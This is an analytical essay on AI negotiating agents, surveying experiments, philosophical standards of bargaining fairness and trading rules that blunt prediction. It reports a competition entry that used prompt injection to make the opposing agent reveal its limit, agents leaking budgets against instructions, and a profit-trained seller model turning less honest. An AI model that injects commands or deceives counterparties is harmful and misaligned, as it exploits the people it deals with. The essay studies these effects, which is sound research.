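Zhu and colleagues estimated what a weaker agent costs its user by taking negotiations between two copies of DeepSeek-R1 and replacing one copy with each of three weaker models. A weaker buyer raised the average price by about 1–2%, and a weaker seller lowered it by about 7–14%. These figures come from only the 39 cases in which every pairing reached a deal, so they leave out the cost of failed negotiations. The average price was about $1.4 million, so expensive properties dominate the result.

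The seller's model generally affected the discount more than the buyer's model did. Changing the buyer's model moved the average discount by at most 2.6 percentage points when GPT-3.5 was the seller, while changing the seller's model moved it by up to 14.9 points when GPT-3.5 was the buyer. If the same held for car sales, the dealer would gain more from a better agent than Dana would.

The Yale study of 15,000 simulated negotiations, by Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, also compared whole models and did not measure what any of them predicted. As a seller, OpenAI's o3 closed nearly all the worthwhile deals in the Yale study but fewer deals than average at every budget level in the other study, so a model's results depend partly on the set-up.

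Zhu and colleagues found that buyers with larger budgets got smaller discounts on the same products, with a gap of nearly nine percentage points between the extremes. This resembles an effect of prediction, although the sellers did not start out knowing the budgets. The researchers attribute the gap to the buyers' own agents, which tended to stop haggling once a price was within budget. Part of the gap may also arise because a buyer whose budget is below the list price can only buy at a discount. A price that rises with a buyer's limit therefore does not prove that the seller has estimated that limit.

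The other finding is closer to Dana's situation. Some sellers asked early on how much the buyer could spend, and many buyers told them, against their instructions. The sellers then based their offers on that figure, even when it was above the list price, and some buyers paid more than the list price without objecting. The DeepSeek models and the newer OpenAI ones avoided this as buyers. The researchers found the pattern by reading a sample of conversations. They did not randomly choose which sellers would know the budget, so they could not estimate how much that knowledge was worth.

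### A market with real belongings

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested unequal agents by having them buy and sell people's own belongings. In December 2025, 69 of the company's employees each received $100 to spend. The company's AI model Claude interviewed them for less than ten minutes about what they would sell, what they might buy and at what prices. Their agents then advertised, haggled and closed deals on the messaging platform Slack without consulting anyone.

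The company ran four such markets at the same time. In two of them, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, the company's most capable model at the time. In the other two, each person's agent had an even chance of running on Opus or on Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model. The deals were binding in only one of the all-Opus markets, where agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total and the participants met to hand over the goods.

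Anthropic could compare the models fairly directly because people were assigned models at random and the same people and items appeared in all four markets. The p-value in the table is the probability of a difference at least this large if the model had no effect.

| Outcome | Opus compared with Haiku | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Price a seller received for the same item | $2.68 higher | 0.030 |
| Price a buyer paid for the same item | $2.45 lower | 0.015 |
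| Deals per person | 2.07 more | 0.001 |
| Chance that an item sold | 6.6 percentage points higher | 0.057 |
| Satisfaction with a deal, from 1 to 7 | 0.22 points higher | 0.378 |

The price differences are large for a market where the median item sold for $12. A small part of them may come from Opus finding more eager buyers rather than haggling better, because the agents chose whom to trade with.

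The experiment isolates the effect of the model, but it doesn't show whether prediction caused that effect. When Opus sold a laboratory-grown ruby, it asked for $60, and several buyers bid the price up to $65. Haiku asked $40 for the same stone and let a buyer talk it down to $35. The higher opening price and competition between buyers could explain the difference even if Opus never estimated what a particular buyer would pay.

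### Losing without noticing

The participants who did worse did not seem to notice. Afterwards, they rated the fairness of individual deals on a scale from 1 (unfair to one side) to 7 (unfair to the other), where 4 meant fair to both. Deals made by Opus averaged 4.05 and deals made by Haiku averaged 4.06.

Participants also ranked the four sets of deals their agents had made. In the two mixed markets, 28 people were represented by Opus in one and Haiku in the other. Seventeen preferred Opus's deals, and 11 preferred Haiku's. If each person had been equally likely to prefer either, a split at least this uneven would occur about 35% of the time.

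This evidence is weaker than it may seem. With only 28 people, a test would usually miss a real preference of 60% to 40%. An average rating near 4 is also consistent with unfairness in both directions, since ratings of 2 and 6 average to 4. And people ranked whole sets of items, so someone who got a bicycle they wanted may reasonably not have cared about paying $2 more for it. The results show no sign that people noticed their disadvantage, but they don't prove that people are unable to notice it.

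Still, the participants were better placed to notice than most customers would be. They saw the results of all four markets side by side, although they did not know which model had represented them. Dana would see only one price. If the agent's precise estimate leads it to charge her $11,600, she won't know that a less certain agent would have asked for $10,800. Project Deal did not test this kind of loss, but Dana would find it at least as hard to detect.

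### The model or its instructions

Some participants in Project Deal asked for a friendly agent and others for a tough one. Sellers who asked for aggressive bargaining received about $6 more per item, but almost all of that came from the higher asking prices they had set in their interviews. After accounting for those prices, Anthropic found no clear benefit from aggressive instructions for sellers. It found no clear benefit for buyers either. People chose their own instructions, however, so this comparison is less reliable than the one between models.

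Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) was a more controlled sequel. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away and spent about five minutes telling Claude what they liked to read. Their agents then traded the books with one another. Each person also ranked ten books, which let the researchers check how well the agent had understood that person's tastes. The agent's ranking matched the person's for 61% of pairs of books.

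Ten books make 45 pairs, so the agent judged 27 pairs correctly on average, compared with 22 or 23 by guessing. Anthropic calls this surprisingly good for such a short chat. It also found that the market fell short mainly because the agents knew too little about their own participants, not because they traded badly.

This experiment does measure prediction, but the agent was predicting its own principal, who was trying to help. A dealer's agent has to learn about a buyer who may be hiding what she wants. The dealer's agent could still have an advantage if it can draw on thousands of earlier sales, which the book agents could not do.

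The researchers then reran the trading dozens of times with different models and instructions. The model affected an agent's results more than the instructions did. According to 凤凰网科技's *未来买东西不用自己砍价？* (2026), a Chinese account of a Financial Times report, agents told to be tough and ruthless did slightly better than others. Some cooperative agents accepted books their owners had ranked lower so that everyone would get one.

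When every agent runs on the same model, instructions can matter a great deal. For *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025), Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues held a competition at MIT in which 253 people from more than 50 countries wrote instructions for GPT-4o-mini. Each entrant's agent negotiated with every other entrant's over the price of a chair, the terms of a lease and a job offer, for a total of about 120,000 negotiations. Entrants could test and revise their instructions before the final round, which may also be why wording mattered more here than in Project Deal.

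Another language model scored each set of instructions for warmth, meaning friendliness and sympathy, and for dominance, meaning assertiveness and a focus on one's own interests. Warm agents reached more deals but got less out of them. In the lease and job negotiations, where the two sides could trade concessions on different terms, the extra deals still gave warm agents higher scores overall. Dominant agents got more out of their deals but reduced the total gain for the two sides, and they were no more likely to reach a deal.

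In terms of the offer rule, warmth seems to have raised the chance of acceptance, and dominance seems to have raised the profit from each deal. But Vaccaro and colleagues let entrants choose how warm or dominant to make their agents instead of assigning these traits at random, so the warmest instructions may have been better in other ways too. Neither trait measures how well an agent predicted its counterpart.

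### Getting the other side to reveal its limit

The two most successful entries in the competition both used information about the other side. The one with the best overall results instructed its agent to prepare for each negotiation by reasoning step by step about its own goals and price limits, the counterpart's likely priorities, what each side knew, and several possible strategies. The agent reached a deal in 81% of its negotiations. It scored higher than 93% of entries on the value it claimed for itself and higher than 97% on its counterparts' satisfaction. Thinking about the counterpart may have contributed to these results, but it was only one part of the preparation.

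The entry that claimed the most value used a cruder method, prompt injection, which means hiding a command in a message so that the model reading it obeys. The command made the other agent reveal what it was prepared to offer. Whenever that agent then proposed something worse, the winning agent asked how it was supposed to accept that, a technique from the negotiation writer Chris Voss. Its counterparts were among the least satisfied in the competition.

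This agent used what it learned to get a larger share, unlike the informed sellers in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*. The result doesn't show how much the information alone was worth, because the entry also applied pressure in a particular way. To separate the two effects, researchers would have to run the same entry without the injected command.

This tactic, like the fake administrator's commands in Diplomacy, threatens Dana only if she sends an agent. The agent has to know her limit to be useful. Newer models may resist such commands better than GPT-4o-mini did, but the tactic has not disappeared. 凤凰网科技 reports that Vaccaro has since run more than 180,000 negotiations between AI agents over employment contracts and leases. In one, an agent tried prompt injection to obtain confidential information.

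### People against agents

In another part of the MIT competition, 259 people faced the agents in 1,550 negotiations, with prizes for the people who did best. Their ratings of the agents had a correlation of 0.54 with the ratings other AI agents gave, so an agent that other AI agents rate as pleasant to deal with will often seem pleasant to a person too.

The paper's main results cover these ratings, not the prices people got. Data collection was also at an early stage. The researchers calculated that ranking the agents reliably would take at least 100 negotiations per agent, but the 1,550 negotiations average only about six per entry. The results therefore can't show whether a dominant agent, or one that prepared by thinking about its counterpart, would have charged Dana more.

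People are sometimes the stronger side. PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026) describes an AI agent that ran a shop in The Wall Street Journal's newsroom. Journalists talked it into giving away a PlayStation 5, a live fish and the rest of its stock. This was a demonstration, not a controlled experiment, but it illustrates how poorly an agent can do if it gives in to persuasion.

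People may also change how they bargain as they get used to AI agents. Qian and colleagues suggest that people who often deal with generous language models may start to push harder, and those who often deal with agents like the Bayesian ones may stop making fair offers themselves. An experiment with first-time players could miss both changes. Its results might apply better to an occasional buyer like Dana than to a purchasing manager who haggles with a supplier's agent every week.

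## What could make such a bargain unfair

A shop has an old lamp that it would otherwise throw away. One buyer would pay up to $80 for it. The shop's agent predicts this and asks for $79, and the buyer accepts. The shop gains $79 and the buyer gains $1. If the agent had known only that buyers' limits were spread evenly between $0 and $100, it would have asked for $50.

People who call the $79 price unfair may object to how the two sides reached the deal, how they divided the gain, or how much the prediction cost the buyer, or they may think the shop took advantage of a weakness. Each objection depends on a different standard of fairness, and the lamp's price meets some standards better than others.

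### Honesty and silence

Under a process standard, a bargain is fair if neither side lies or makes threats and both have a real chance to refuse. The shop's agent told no lies, and refusing would have cost the buyer only $1. So the price is fair by this standard, unless the agent also had a duty to tell him what it knew.

The Roman statesman Cicero discussed the duty to disclose in book III of *De Officiis*, his treatise on moral obligations. In his example, an honest merchant brings grain from Alexandria to Rhodes during a famine. He passed other grain ships on the way, so he knows that relief is coming, but the Rhodians do not. Cicero asks whether the merchant may keep quiet and sell at the famine price.

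The Stoic philosophers Diogenes of Babylonia and his pupil Antipater disagreed about how much a seller must disclose. Diogenes thought that a seller must declare the defects the law requires him to and must not misrepresent anything, but may otherwise get the best price he can. Antipater thought that the buyer should know everything the seller knows, because people have a duty to serve one another. Diogenes answered that not revealing a fact is different from concealing it, and that a merchant who owed his customers so much might as well give the grain away. Cicero decided that the merchant should have told the Rhodians. In his view, silence becomes concealment when someone tries, for profit, to keep others from learning what they have an interest in knowing.

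The US Supreme Court took a more permissive view in *Laidlaw v. Organ* (1817). One Sunday in February 1815, Hector Organ learned in New Orleans that Britain and the United States had signed a peace treaty. Soon after sunrise he called on Francis Girault, a tobacco merchant who had not heard the news, and bought 111 large barrels of tobacco for $7,544.69. Girault asked whether there was any news that might raise the price, and Organ stayed silent. The news became public that morning, and the tobacco's value rose by 30% to 50%. The sellers took the tobacco back, and Organ sued.

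Chief Justice John Marshall held that Organ had no duty to share the news. He reasoned that such a duty would be hard to limit where "the means of intelligence are equally accessible to both parties". But neither side was allowed to do anything to mislead the other, and the Court ordered a new trial because a jury should have decided whether Organ had done so.

Unlike Girault and the Rhodians, the lamp's buyer already knows what the agent predicted, which is his own limit. He doesn't know that the agent has estimated it, that the shop would accept almost anything, or what other customers pay. Diogenes would let the agent keep quiet about all of this, and Cicero probably would not. But Cicero also thought that an honest buyer hides nothing to get a better price, and that both sides should state once what they will give or take. Under that rule, the buyer would have to announce his $80 limit.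 Anyone who thinks buyers may keep their limits secret needs another reason to object to the agent's silence.

Marshall's reasoning suggests that a bargain can be unfair when one side has no way to get the information the other side uses. Organ's lawyer attributed his client's success partly to getting up earlier, and called the equality of knowledge that the sellers wanted "romantic". Girault, one of the sellers, could have heard the news first on another day, but the lamp's buyer cannot get the shop's records of its earlier customers, however hard he tries. One can therefore consistently accept Organ's silence and object to the agent's.

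### How to divide the gain

Under an outcome standard, a bargain's fairness depends on how much each side gets. If the buyer and the shop value every dollar alike, an equal split, the Nash solution and the later solution in Kalai and Smorodinsky's *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem* (1975) all put the lamp's price at $40.

Nash required that the parties' choice stay the same when some of the options they did not choose disappear. Kalai and Smorodinsky instead required that if the options change so that one side could gain more for any given gain to the other, that side should not end up with less. Their solution starts from the most that each side could gain without leaving the other worse off than with no deal. Each side then gets the same fraction of its own maximum, and that fraction is as large as possible.

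The two solutions differ if the buyer values the lamp at $80 but has only $50 to spend. The Nash price is still $40, because the prices that have become impossible were not the ones the parties would have chosen. In Kalai and Smorodinsky's solution, the most the shop can now gain is $50, while the buyer could still gain $80. The price p therefore satisfies

(80 − p)/80 = p/50,

which gives about $30.80. Each side gets about 62% of the most it could have hoped for.

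The shop would prefer Nash's reasoning, and the buyer would prefer Kalai and Smorodinsky's. Nalebuff (2019) warns that each side will pick the principle that favours it. He describes negotiating over a saving of $5 million with a company 2,000 times as large as his. He adds that even when both sides accept the same principles, they can reach different answers by framing the problem differently.

All three rules put the price far below $79, but none of them forbids prediction. An agent must estimate what the lamp is worth to the buyer before it can charge him half that amount, and two agents that apply the same rule to different estimates will ask for different prices.

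A deal can also be unfair even when the gain is divided fairly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* (2001) gives the example of a hiker lost in the desert who pays $1,000 for a bottle of water. If staying alive is worth $1 million to the hiker, the hiker gets 99.9% of the gain, so by the equal-split rule the hiker is taking advantage of the seller. In another of its examples, a robbed traveller must sell her phone at once. She would accept $100, and the only available buyer would pay $200. With more time she might have sold the phone for $1,000, but the Nash price is $150 because the formula uses the $100 she would accept in desperation.

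### Compared with no prediction

A third standard is that nobody should end up worse off than if neither party had a predictive model of the other. Without prediction, the lamp's buyer would have paid $50, so the $79 price cost him an extra $29 and is unfair by this standard. Someone who would pay at most $40 would not have bought the lamp at $50. If the agent predicts this and asks for $39, that person gains $1 and nobody loses.

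The same $79 price can pass or fail depending on what other customers would pay. Suppose half of them would pay $80 and half only $30. A shop that couldn't tell them apart would charge everyone $80, because that earns an average of $40 per customer, while charging $30 earns only $30. Compared with that $80 price, the prediction saves the buyer $1.

The baseline is also hard to check, since only the shop knows what it would have charged. If a rule let the agent use predictions only to give discounts, the shop could claim that its normal price was $100 and call $79 a discount.

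### Taking advantage of weakness or need

A deal can benefit both sides and still be exploitative. A hiker dying of thirst is better off paying $1,000 for water than going without, but worse off than if the price were fair. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Alan Wertheimer defines the fair price as what goods would sell for in a hypothetical competitive market without unequal information or undue pressure. At that price, neither side takes special unfair advantage of the other's vulnerability or limited ability to make decisions.

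In a competitive market, the lamp would not sell for $79, because another seller would offer a similar one for less. But this doesn't settle whether the shop exploited anyone. A person who forgot their lunch would pay more than usual for a sandwich, but charging them the usual price isn't wrong. Nor is it wrong for universities to sell information that their students lack. Critics of Wertheimer conclude that pressure and unequal knowledge make a bargain unfair only in some cases, depending on how severe they are and where they came from.

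John Locke thought it unjust to single out a buyer for a higher price. A merchant could charge more for grain in famine-struck Dunkirk than in Ostend, he thought, because everyone in Dunkirk faced the same market. But it would be unjust to charge the captain of a ship in distress £5,000 for an anchor that usually sold for £100. By Locke's test, charging this buyer $79 for the lamp is unjust if other customers can buy it for $50, even if the buyer is not in distress.

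Some philosophers doubt that such a deal can be wrong. The shop has no duty to sell the lamp, so they ask how selling it at a price that benefits both sides could be worse than not selling it. Most theorists of exploitation reject this argument because it would also excuse the water seller. They usually hold that exploitation is wrong because it is unfair, but Ferguson disputes this in *Exploitation's grounding problem*.

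Ferguson has also proposed that an exploiter must believe, or be negligent in not believing, that the gain wrongs the other person. This condition is harder to apply when an AI agent does the bargaining, because the manager who profits may never see the price or the reason for it. Manchon (2026), in *AI agents are deciding who captures the value*, calls this "functional innocence", where everyone in a chain of decisions can honestly say that they decided nothing. They may still be negligent, because a dealer who sets an agent to get the highest price should find out how it does so.

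### Predicting a value or a vulnerability

A buyer may be willing to pay $80 for a lamp because he loves it or because he mistakes it for an antique. Bar-Gill (2019), in *Algorithmic Price Discrimination*, argues that the difference matters because sellers can profit from predicting customers' mistakes as well as their preferences. At a price of $79, the buyer gains $1 if the lamp is worth $80 to him, but loses $19 if it turns out to be worth only $60. Sales based on such mistakes can also be wasteful, because the product may be worth less to the buyer than it cost the seller.

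Panic and fatigue can have the same effect. Suppose Dana would normally pay $12,000 for the hatchback, but after two hours of messages she would agree to $12,300 just to be finished. The car is worth no more to her, so an agent that charges the extra $300 has predicted a vulnerability. One way to distinguish a vulnerability from the car's value to her is to ask what she would pay if she were rested, calm and well informed.

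That test does not catch every kind of vulnerability. Locke's captain may be calm and correct that the anchor is worth £5,000 to him, because without it he could lose his ship. His vulnerability is a need, and the question is whether the seller charges him more than others because of it. Dana's Monday deadline is a milder case. Most people would probably let the dealer charge extra for preparing the car quickly, but not for having learned that she was desperate.

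The offer rule gives an agent no reason to make this distinction. A model trained on past sales can learn that people give way late at night without anyone intending it to exploit tired customers.

Surveys suggest that people care why prices differ. Lyons and Sugden (2021), in *Transactional fairness and pricing practices in consumer markets*, describe a British survey about a man who had stayed with his insurer for five years and paid £500, while the same firm quoted £300 to a new customer with an identical house. Only 9% of respondents thought this fair, but 80% thought it fair that someone could save £75 by shopping around. Most accepted that effort could earn a lower price, but not that an insurer should charge an existing customer more. Some may simply have thought loyalty deserves a reward.

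Lyons and Sugden propose a standard of "transactional fairness" that depends on how a firm treats each customer, regardless of the effect on total welfare or equality. Under this standard, a firm could be at fault for setting a trap for inattentive customers even if other customers gained more than the inattentive ones lost.

### The case for allowing prediction

Good negotiators have always predicted what the other side will accept, and people generally admire the skill. Cicero himself quotes the Stoic Chrysippus, who thought that a runner should try his hardest to win but must not trip a rival. It is not obvious that estimating a buyer's limit counts as tripping. Sellers would also have less reason to gather information if they could never profit from knowing more than their customers. According to the notes to *Laidlaw v. Organ*, most writers on natural law saw the Rhodes merchant's profit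 as a fair reward for arriving first and for the risk of the voyage.

Prediction can also lead to deals that would otherwise not happen. Steinberg (2019), in *Big Data and Personalized Pricing*, imagines a gallon of milk that sells for $5. Bill would pay up to $20 and Alex only $4, so Alex goes without. A seller who knows both limits can charge Bill $20 and Alex $4, collecting $24 instead of $5. If Bill is richer than Alex, charging him more also reduces the inequality between them.

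Equal prices do not treat people equally in every sense. At $5, Bill gains $15 of value from the milk and Alex gains nothing. *Much Ado About Price Discrimination* (Marcoux, 2006) disputes the common view that treating buyers equally means charging them all the same price. It is also unclear whether Bill has a right to a bargain. If he had missed a sale at $4 and bought the milk for $20 anyway, few people would say that anyone had wronged him.

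Personalised prices would have left ZipRecruiter's customers worse off as a group, but Dubé and Misra found that such prices could still increase overall welfare under standard measures that give extra weight to reducing inequality. Someone who cares more about the worst-off buyers than about the total could therefore favour personalised prices.

This is a strong case for using predictions to lower prices, but a weaker one for letting sellers charge the most each buyer would pay. Alex gains nothing by buying the milk for $4, because that is exactly what it is worth to Alex. And the most a person will pay doesn't always rise with their income. A poor worker who needs a car to keep a job may pay more for one than a rich person who already has two.

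### Why an agent differs from a good salesperson

An AI agent can predict thousands of customers at once, whereas a salesperson reads one at a time and is often wrong. Other sellers may also use the same data. In *Will Pricing Algorithms Spell the End of the Fair Market Price?* (Blog of the APA, 2026), Alexandra Frye imagines a market trader who knows her income, how urgently she needs an item, whether she is tired and how much she dislikes confrontation. If she walks away, the trader at the next stall knows the same things and quotes the same price.

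Steinberg thinks this defeats part of the purpose of markets, which is to let buyers keep some of the gain by shopping around. One objection is that another trader could win the sale by charging a dollar less, but he replies that sellers can personalise prices only where competition is already weak. His argument is therefore strongest where buyers have few alternatives or can't easily compare them, and weaker if Dana can get a firm quote for an identical car elsewhere.

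A further complaint is that the agent uses Dana's own data against her. This is most convincing when she gave the data for another purpose. Dana stated her income to get a loan, and the agent may use it to charge her more for the car. Students who apply for financial aid, by contrast, reveal their family's income to get a lower price, and they know that the college will use it that way. The complaint is weaker for Dana's offers, since everyone who haggles knows that an offer reveals something.

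Customers may also not notice when prediction makes them pay more, just as participants in Project Deal did not notice when a weaker model had represented them. Manchon reports a test in which 437 volunteers bought the same groceries through the delivery company Instacart. At one shop in Washington, D.C., a dozen eggs cost $3.99, $4.28, $4.59 or $4.79 depending on the shopper. Instacart said that it had varied the prices at random and used no personal data, so this was not prediction. But individual shoppers couldn't see the differences, so they couldn't complain about them or look for a better price.

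Finally, Dana doesn't have an equal chance to predict the dealer. When two people haggle, each can watch the other hesitate. But the agent doesn't get tired, and Dana has no record of the prices at which it has given in to other customers. This reply weakens the comparison with human negotiators the most, because people who accept a contest of skill usually assume that both sides can compete.

### Where the standards agree

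The table applies the four standards to different versions of the lamp sale, with $50 as the price without prediction.

| Sale | Process | Outcome | Comparison | Exploitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer would pay $40, pays $20 | Fair | Fair | Fair | Fair |
| Buyer would pay $40, pays $39 | Fair | Unfair | Fair | Probably fair |
| Buyer loves the lamp and would pay $80, pays $79 | Fair, unless the agent had a duty to disclose | Unfair | Unfair | Disputed |
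| Lamp is worth $60 to a buyer who panics and pays $79 | Unclear | Unfair | Unfair | Unfair |
| The agent's lie causes that panic | Unfair | Unfair | Unfair | Unfair |

All four standards allow an agent to use a prediction to sell to someone who would otherwise have gone without, if it shares the gain with them, but they rule out lying to frighten a buyer into paying more than the lamp is worth to him. When the agent notices the buyer's panic but did not cause it, only the process standard leaves room for doubt, because it is unclear whether someone in a panic has a real chance to refuse.

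The hardest case is a calm buyer who knows what she wants and pays almost all that it is worth to her. Dana would be such a buyer if she paid $11,900 for a hatchback that was worth $12,000 to her. The dealer would keep nearly all of the gain, which is unfair by the outcome standard. The price would also be unfair by the comparison standard if she would otherwise have bargained it down, but not if the dealer would otherwise have held out for more than $12,000.

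## Trading rules that reduce the value of prediction

One way to protect Dana from an agent that predicts her well is to police its behaviour. Another is to change the rules of the trade so that the prediction earns the dealer less, an approach economists call mechanism design. A mechanism is the set of rules that turns the parties' offers into a deal and a price. Its designer assumes both sides will use the rules to their own advantage and picks rules that still lead to a good result.

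Stock exchanges offer a precedent. Most handle orders as they arrive, so when news changes a share's value, the fastest trader can buy at the old price before the seller withdraws it. Trading firms therefore spend heavily to be microseconds faster than their rivals. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (Aldridge, 2026) describes a remedy, the frequent batch auction, which treats all orders within a short interval as simultaneous and clears them at one price. Arriving first within the interval gains a trader nothing, so nobody has to ban fast computers. But no price can form between auctions. When Taiwan's exchange switched from batch auctions to continuous trading in 2020, shares in small and medium-sized companies became easier to trade and their prices more accurate.

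Rules that make prediction less useful in bargaining have a cost too, because they prevent some deals that would have benefited both sides.

### Sealed offers in numbers

Suppose a buyer's value v and a seller's cost c are each independently and equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and each side knows only its own number. If every worthwhile trade took place, the total gain per pair would be 1/6, averaged over all pairs, including those with nothing to gain from trading.

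Chatterjee and Samuelson (1983), in *Bargaining under Incomplete Information*, analysed a rule under which both sides submit sealed offers. If the buyer's bid is at least as high as the seller's ask, they trade at the midpoint. This is a double auction with one trader on each side. Each side's best offer depends on its own limit and on what it believes about the other's. In the uniform case, the following offers are best responses to each other:

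bid = (2/3)v + 1/12

ask = (2/3)c + 1/4

A buyer with a value of 0.8 bids 0.617, and a seller with a cost of 0.2 asks 0.383. The price is 0.50 and each side gains 0.30. The buyer bids below their value and the seller asks above their cost because a tougher offer gets them a better price if they still trade. As a result, they trade only if the value exceeds the cost by at least 1/4. The rule achieves 84% of the possible gain on average.

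If the seller's agent predicts the buyer's bid of 0.617, it asks the same amount, and that becomes the price. The seller's gain rises from 0.30 to 0.417, and the buyer's falls from 0.30 to 0.183.

A buyer who knows about the prediction can use it to her advantage. If the agent always matches her bid when the bid covers its cost, her bid is the price, and she is in effect making a take-it-or-leave-it offer. A bid of b succeeds with probability b, so a buyer with value v expects to gain (v − b)b, which is highest when she bids half her value. With a value of 0.8, she bids 0.40. If the agent predicts this bid as well, the seller gains only 0.20, less than it would have gained without prediction. The seller could avoid this by committing its agent to refuse low bids. Otherwise, the seller gains most from predicting the bid when the buyer doesn't know about the prediction.

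### A price neither side can move

A neutral party could instead fix a price of 0.50 before the two sides meet and let each accept or refuse it. The buyer should accept if her value is at least 0.50, and the seller if its cost is at most 0.50. Knowing the other side's limit would not change either answer. The buyer and seller in the example still trade at 0.50 and gain 0.30 each, but the seller no longer earns anything from its prediction.

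This rule is strategy-proof, meaning that neither side can gain by misreporting its limit. Carroll (2019), in *Information Games and Robust Trading Mechanisms*, points out that such rules also give neither side a reason to spend money on learning about the other or hiding from it. He compares this with school admissions in Boston, where parents gathered information about which schools other families would choose because the rules rewarded knowing this. England moved away from similar rules partly because they forced parents to play an "admissions game".

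The fixed price achieves 75% of the possible gain, compared with 84% for the double auction. The two rules miss different deals. A buyer with a value of 0.9 and a seller with a cost of 0.6 would trade at about 0.67 in the auction, but the seller would refuse the fixed price of 0.50. With a value of 0.55 and a cost of 0.45, they would trade at the fixed price but not in the auction. *The Gains from Trade Under Fixed Price Mechanisms* (McAfee, 2007) shows that a fixed price loses at most half of the possible gain when the seller's median cost is below the buyer's median value.

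Whoever sets the price must have no stake in it. The seller would prefer a price of 0.67, which would raise its average gain from 0.0625 to 0.074 and cut the buyer's from 0.0625 to 0.037. The price of Dana's hatchback could come from a published used-car price guide, provided the dealer can't influence the guide or choose the most favourable of several.

### Why some loss is unavoidable

A cleverer rule cannot remove the loss altogether. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved this for one buyer and one seller who each know only their own valuation. The two valuations must be independent, each must be able to fall anywhere within some range, and the ranges must overlap. Both sides care only about their expected gain. Under these conditions, no trading rule can do all of the following:

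- produce a trade whenever the buyer's value exceeds the seller's cost, and only then
- make honest reporting each side's best choice when the other is honest
- leave each side, knowing its own valuation, expecting to do at least as well as by staying away
- work without money from outside

The theorem covers haggling as well as formal auctions. For any way of bargaining, we can imagine a coordinator who asks both sides for their limits and then makes the offers they would have made themselves. If either side could gain by lying to the coordinator, its original offers could not have been its best ones. Any result that no coordinator can achieve with honest reports is therefore impossible under every kind of bargaining.

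Getting both sides to report honestly and make every worthwhile trade can require a subsidy. Suppose the buyer pays the seller's reported cost and the seller receives the buyer's reported value. Neither can improve its price by lying, so both report honestly and every worthwhile trade happens. But if the value is 0.8 and the cost is 0.2, the buyer pays 0.2 and the seller receives 0.8, so someone else has to supply the other 0.6. In the uniform example, the smallest subsidy that works averages 1/6, which equals the entire average gain from trade.

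The theorem would not apply if every dealer's cost were below $9,500 and every interested buyer would pay at least $10,000, because a fixed price of $9,800 would then lose no deals. It also assumes that neither side knows the other's valuation. A seller who can predict the buyer's value exactly misses no worthwhile trade, so a rule that makes prediction worthless also gives up the extra deals that prediction would allow.

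A trading rule makes prediction worthless only if it gives each trader a choice that is best whatever the other does. Hagerty and Rogerson (1987) showed in *Robust Trading Mechanisms* that posted prices are essentially the only such rules. Their result depends on two conditions, which Schwartz and Wen (2018) spell out in *Robust Trading Mechanisms with Budget Surplus and Partial Trade*: neither side may ever end up worse off than without a deal, and the seller must receive everything the buyer pays. The posted price may be drawn at random, as long as the traders can't affect the draw.

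Hagen and Hernando-Veciana (2021), in *Multidimensional Bargaining and Posted Prices*, extended the result to bargaining over several goods, such as a car with a warranty, for rules that involve no randomness. Posted prices also suit people who don't reason very far about what others will do. Crawford (2015), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Level-k Bilateral Trading*, modeled such traders and found that only random posted prices keep reports honest when the designer can't observe how far each trader reasons.

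Other strategy-proof rules become possible if the seller can receive less than the buyer pays. Myerson and Satterthwaite derived the most profitable rule for a broker through whom both sides must trade. In the uniform example, the broker offers the buyer a price of c + 1/2 and the seller a price of v − 1/2, and they trade only if both accept. With a value of 0.8 and a cost of 0.2, the buyer pays 0.70, the seller gets 0.30 and the broker keeps 0.40. The table compares four rules for this value and cost.

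| Rule | Share of the possible gain achieved, on average | Seller's gain without prediction | Seller's gain with prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double auction | 84% | 0.30 | 0.417 |
| Neutral fixed price of 0.50 | 75% | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Profit-seeking broker | 50%, half of it kept by the broker | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Outsider pays the difference | 100%, before the subsidy | 0.60 | 0.60 |

Rules that make prediction useless also block some deals, and that loss can outweigh the benefit. Carroll compared rules by the total gain they guarantee after subtracting whatever the parties spend on spying, signalling and hiding. In his model, with two possible valuations on each side, a strategy-proof rule is sometimes best. But when the deals that a strategy-proof rule would often block are likely to come up, it is better to let one side choose which of two prices to offer, even though this gives that side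 a reason to investigate the other. A trading rule does worst in his model when each side has to pay to keep damaging information from coming out. Dana would be in that position if the only way to hide her income from the dealer were to take a more expensive loan elsewhere.

### Sealed offers in practice

If each side makes a single sealed offer, an agent can't start high and lower its price until the buyer accepts, as the most successful seller did in the simulations by Bergemann and colleagues. The dealer's agent has to rely on what it already knew about Dana, which may still be enough to predict her bid and match it.

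Language models have not always benefited from knowing the other side's limit. In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) had pairs of AI agents bargain over cheap goods such as rice and soap. In each of up to six rounds, both sides made simultaneous offers and exchanged messages. When only the seller knew both limits, the buyer got 58% to 70% of the surplus in completed and failed deals combined, depending on the model. Uninformed sellers also did better than informed buyers. The uninformed agents usually opened with an offer beyond the other side's real limit. The informed agents made softer opening offers and conceded more, as if knowing that a deal was possible made them eager to settle.

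Training can remove this protection. The researchers trained a small model as a seller, rewarding it only for its share of the surplus. Prices moved in its favour by 35% to 47% of the surplus, depending on the training method, and the seller became less honest. With one method, the average price was above the buyer's limit. These buyers were AI agents that failed to respect their limits, and a person might have walked away. But a dealer has a strong incentive to train an agent for profit, so Dana can't count on the agent to bargain gently.

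Sealed offers can work worse when both sides have good predictions. In *Who Should Know What?*, Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026) ran one-shot auctions with three buyers and three sellers, all using the same model. The agents knew either everyone's exact figures or only how the traders ranked by value or cost. Groups of Claude Opus 5.5 agents achieved 94.6% of the possible gain with the rankings, but only 64.1% with the exact figures. For Grok 4.7, the share fell from 97.4% to 62.1%. With the exact figures, sellers asked for more and buyers mostly offered less, so buyers' offers were often below sellers' asking prices. Under this rule, then, Dana might not be better off with an agent that predicts as well as the dealer's.

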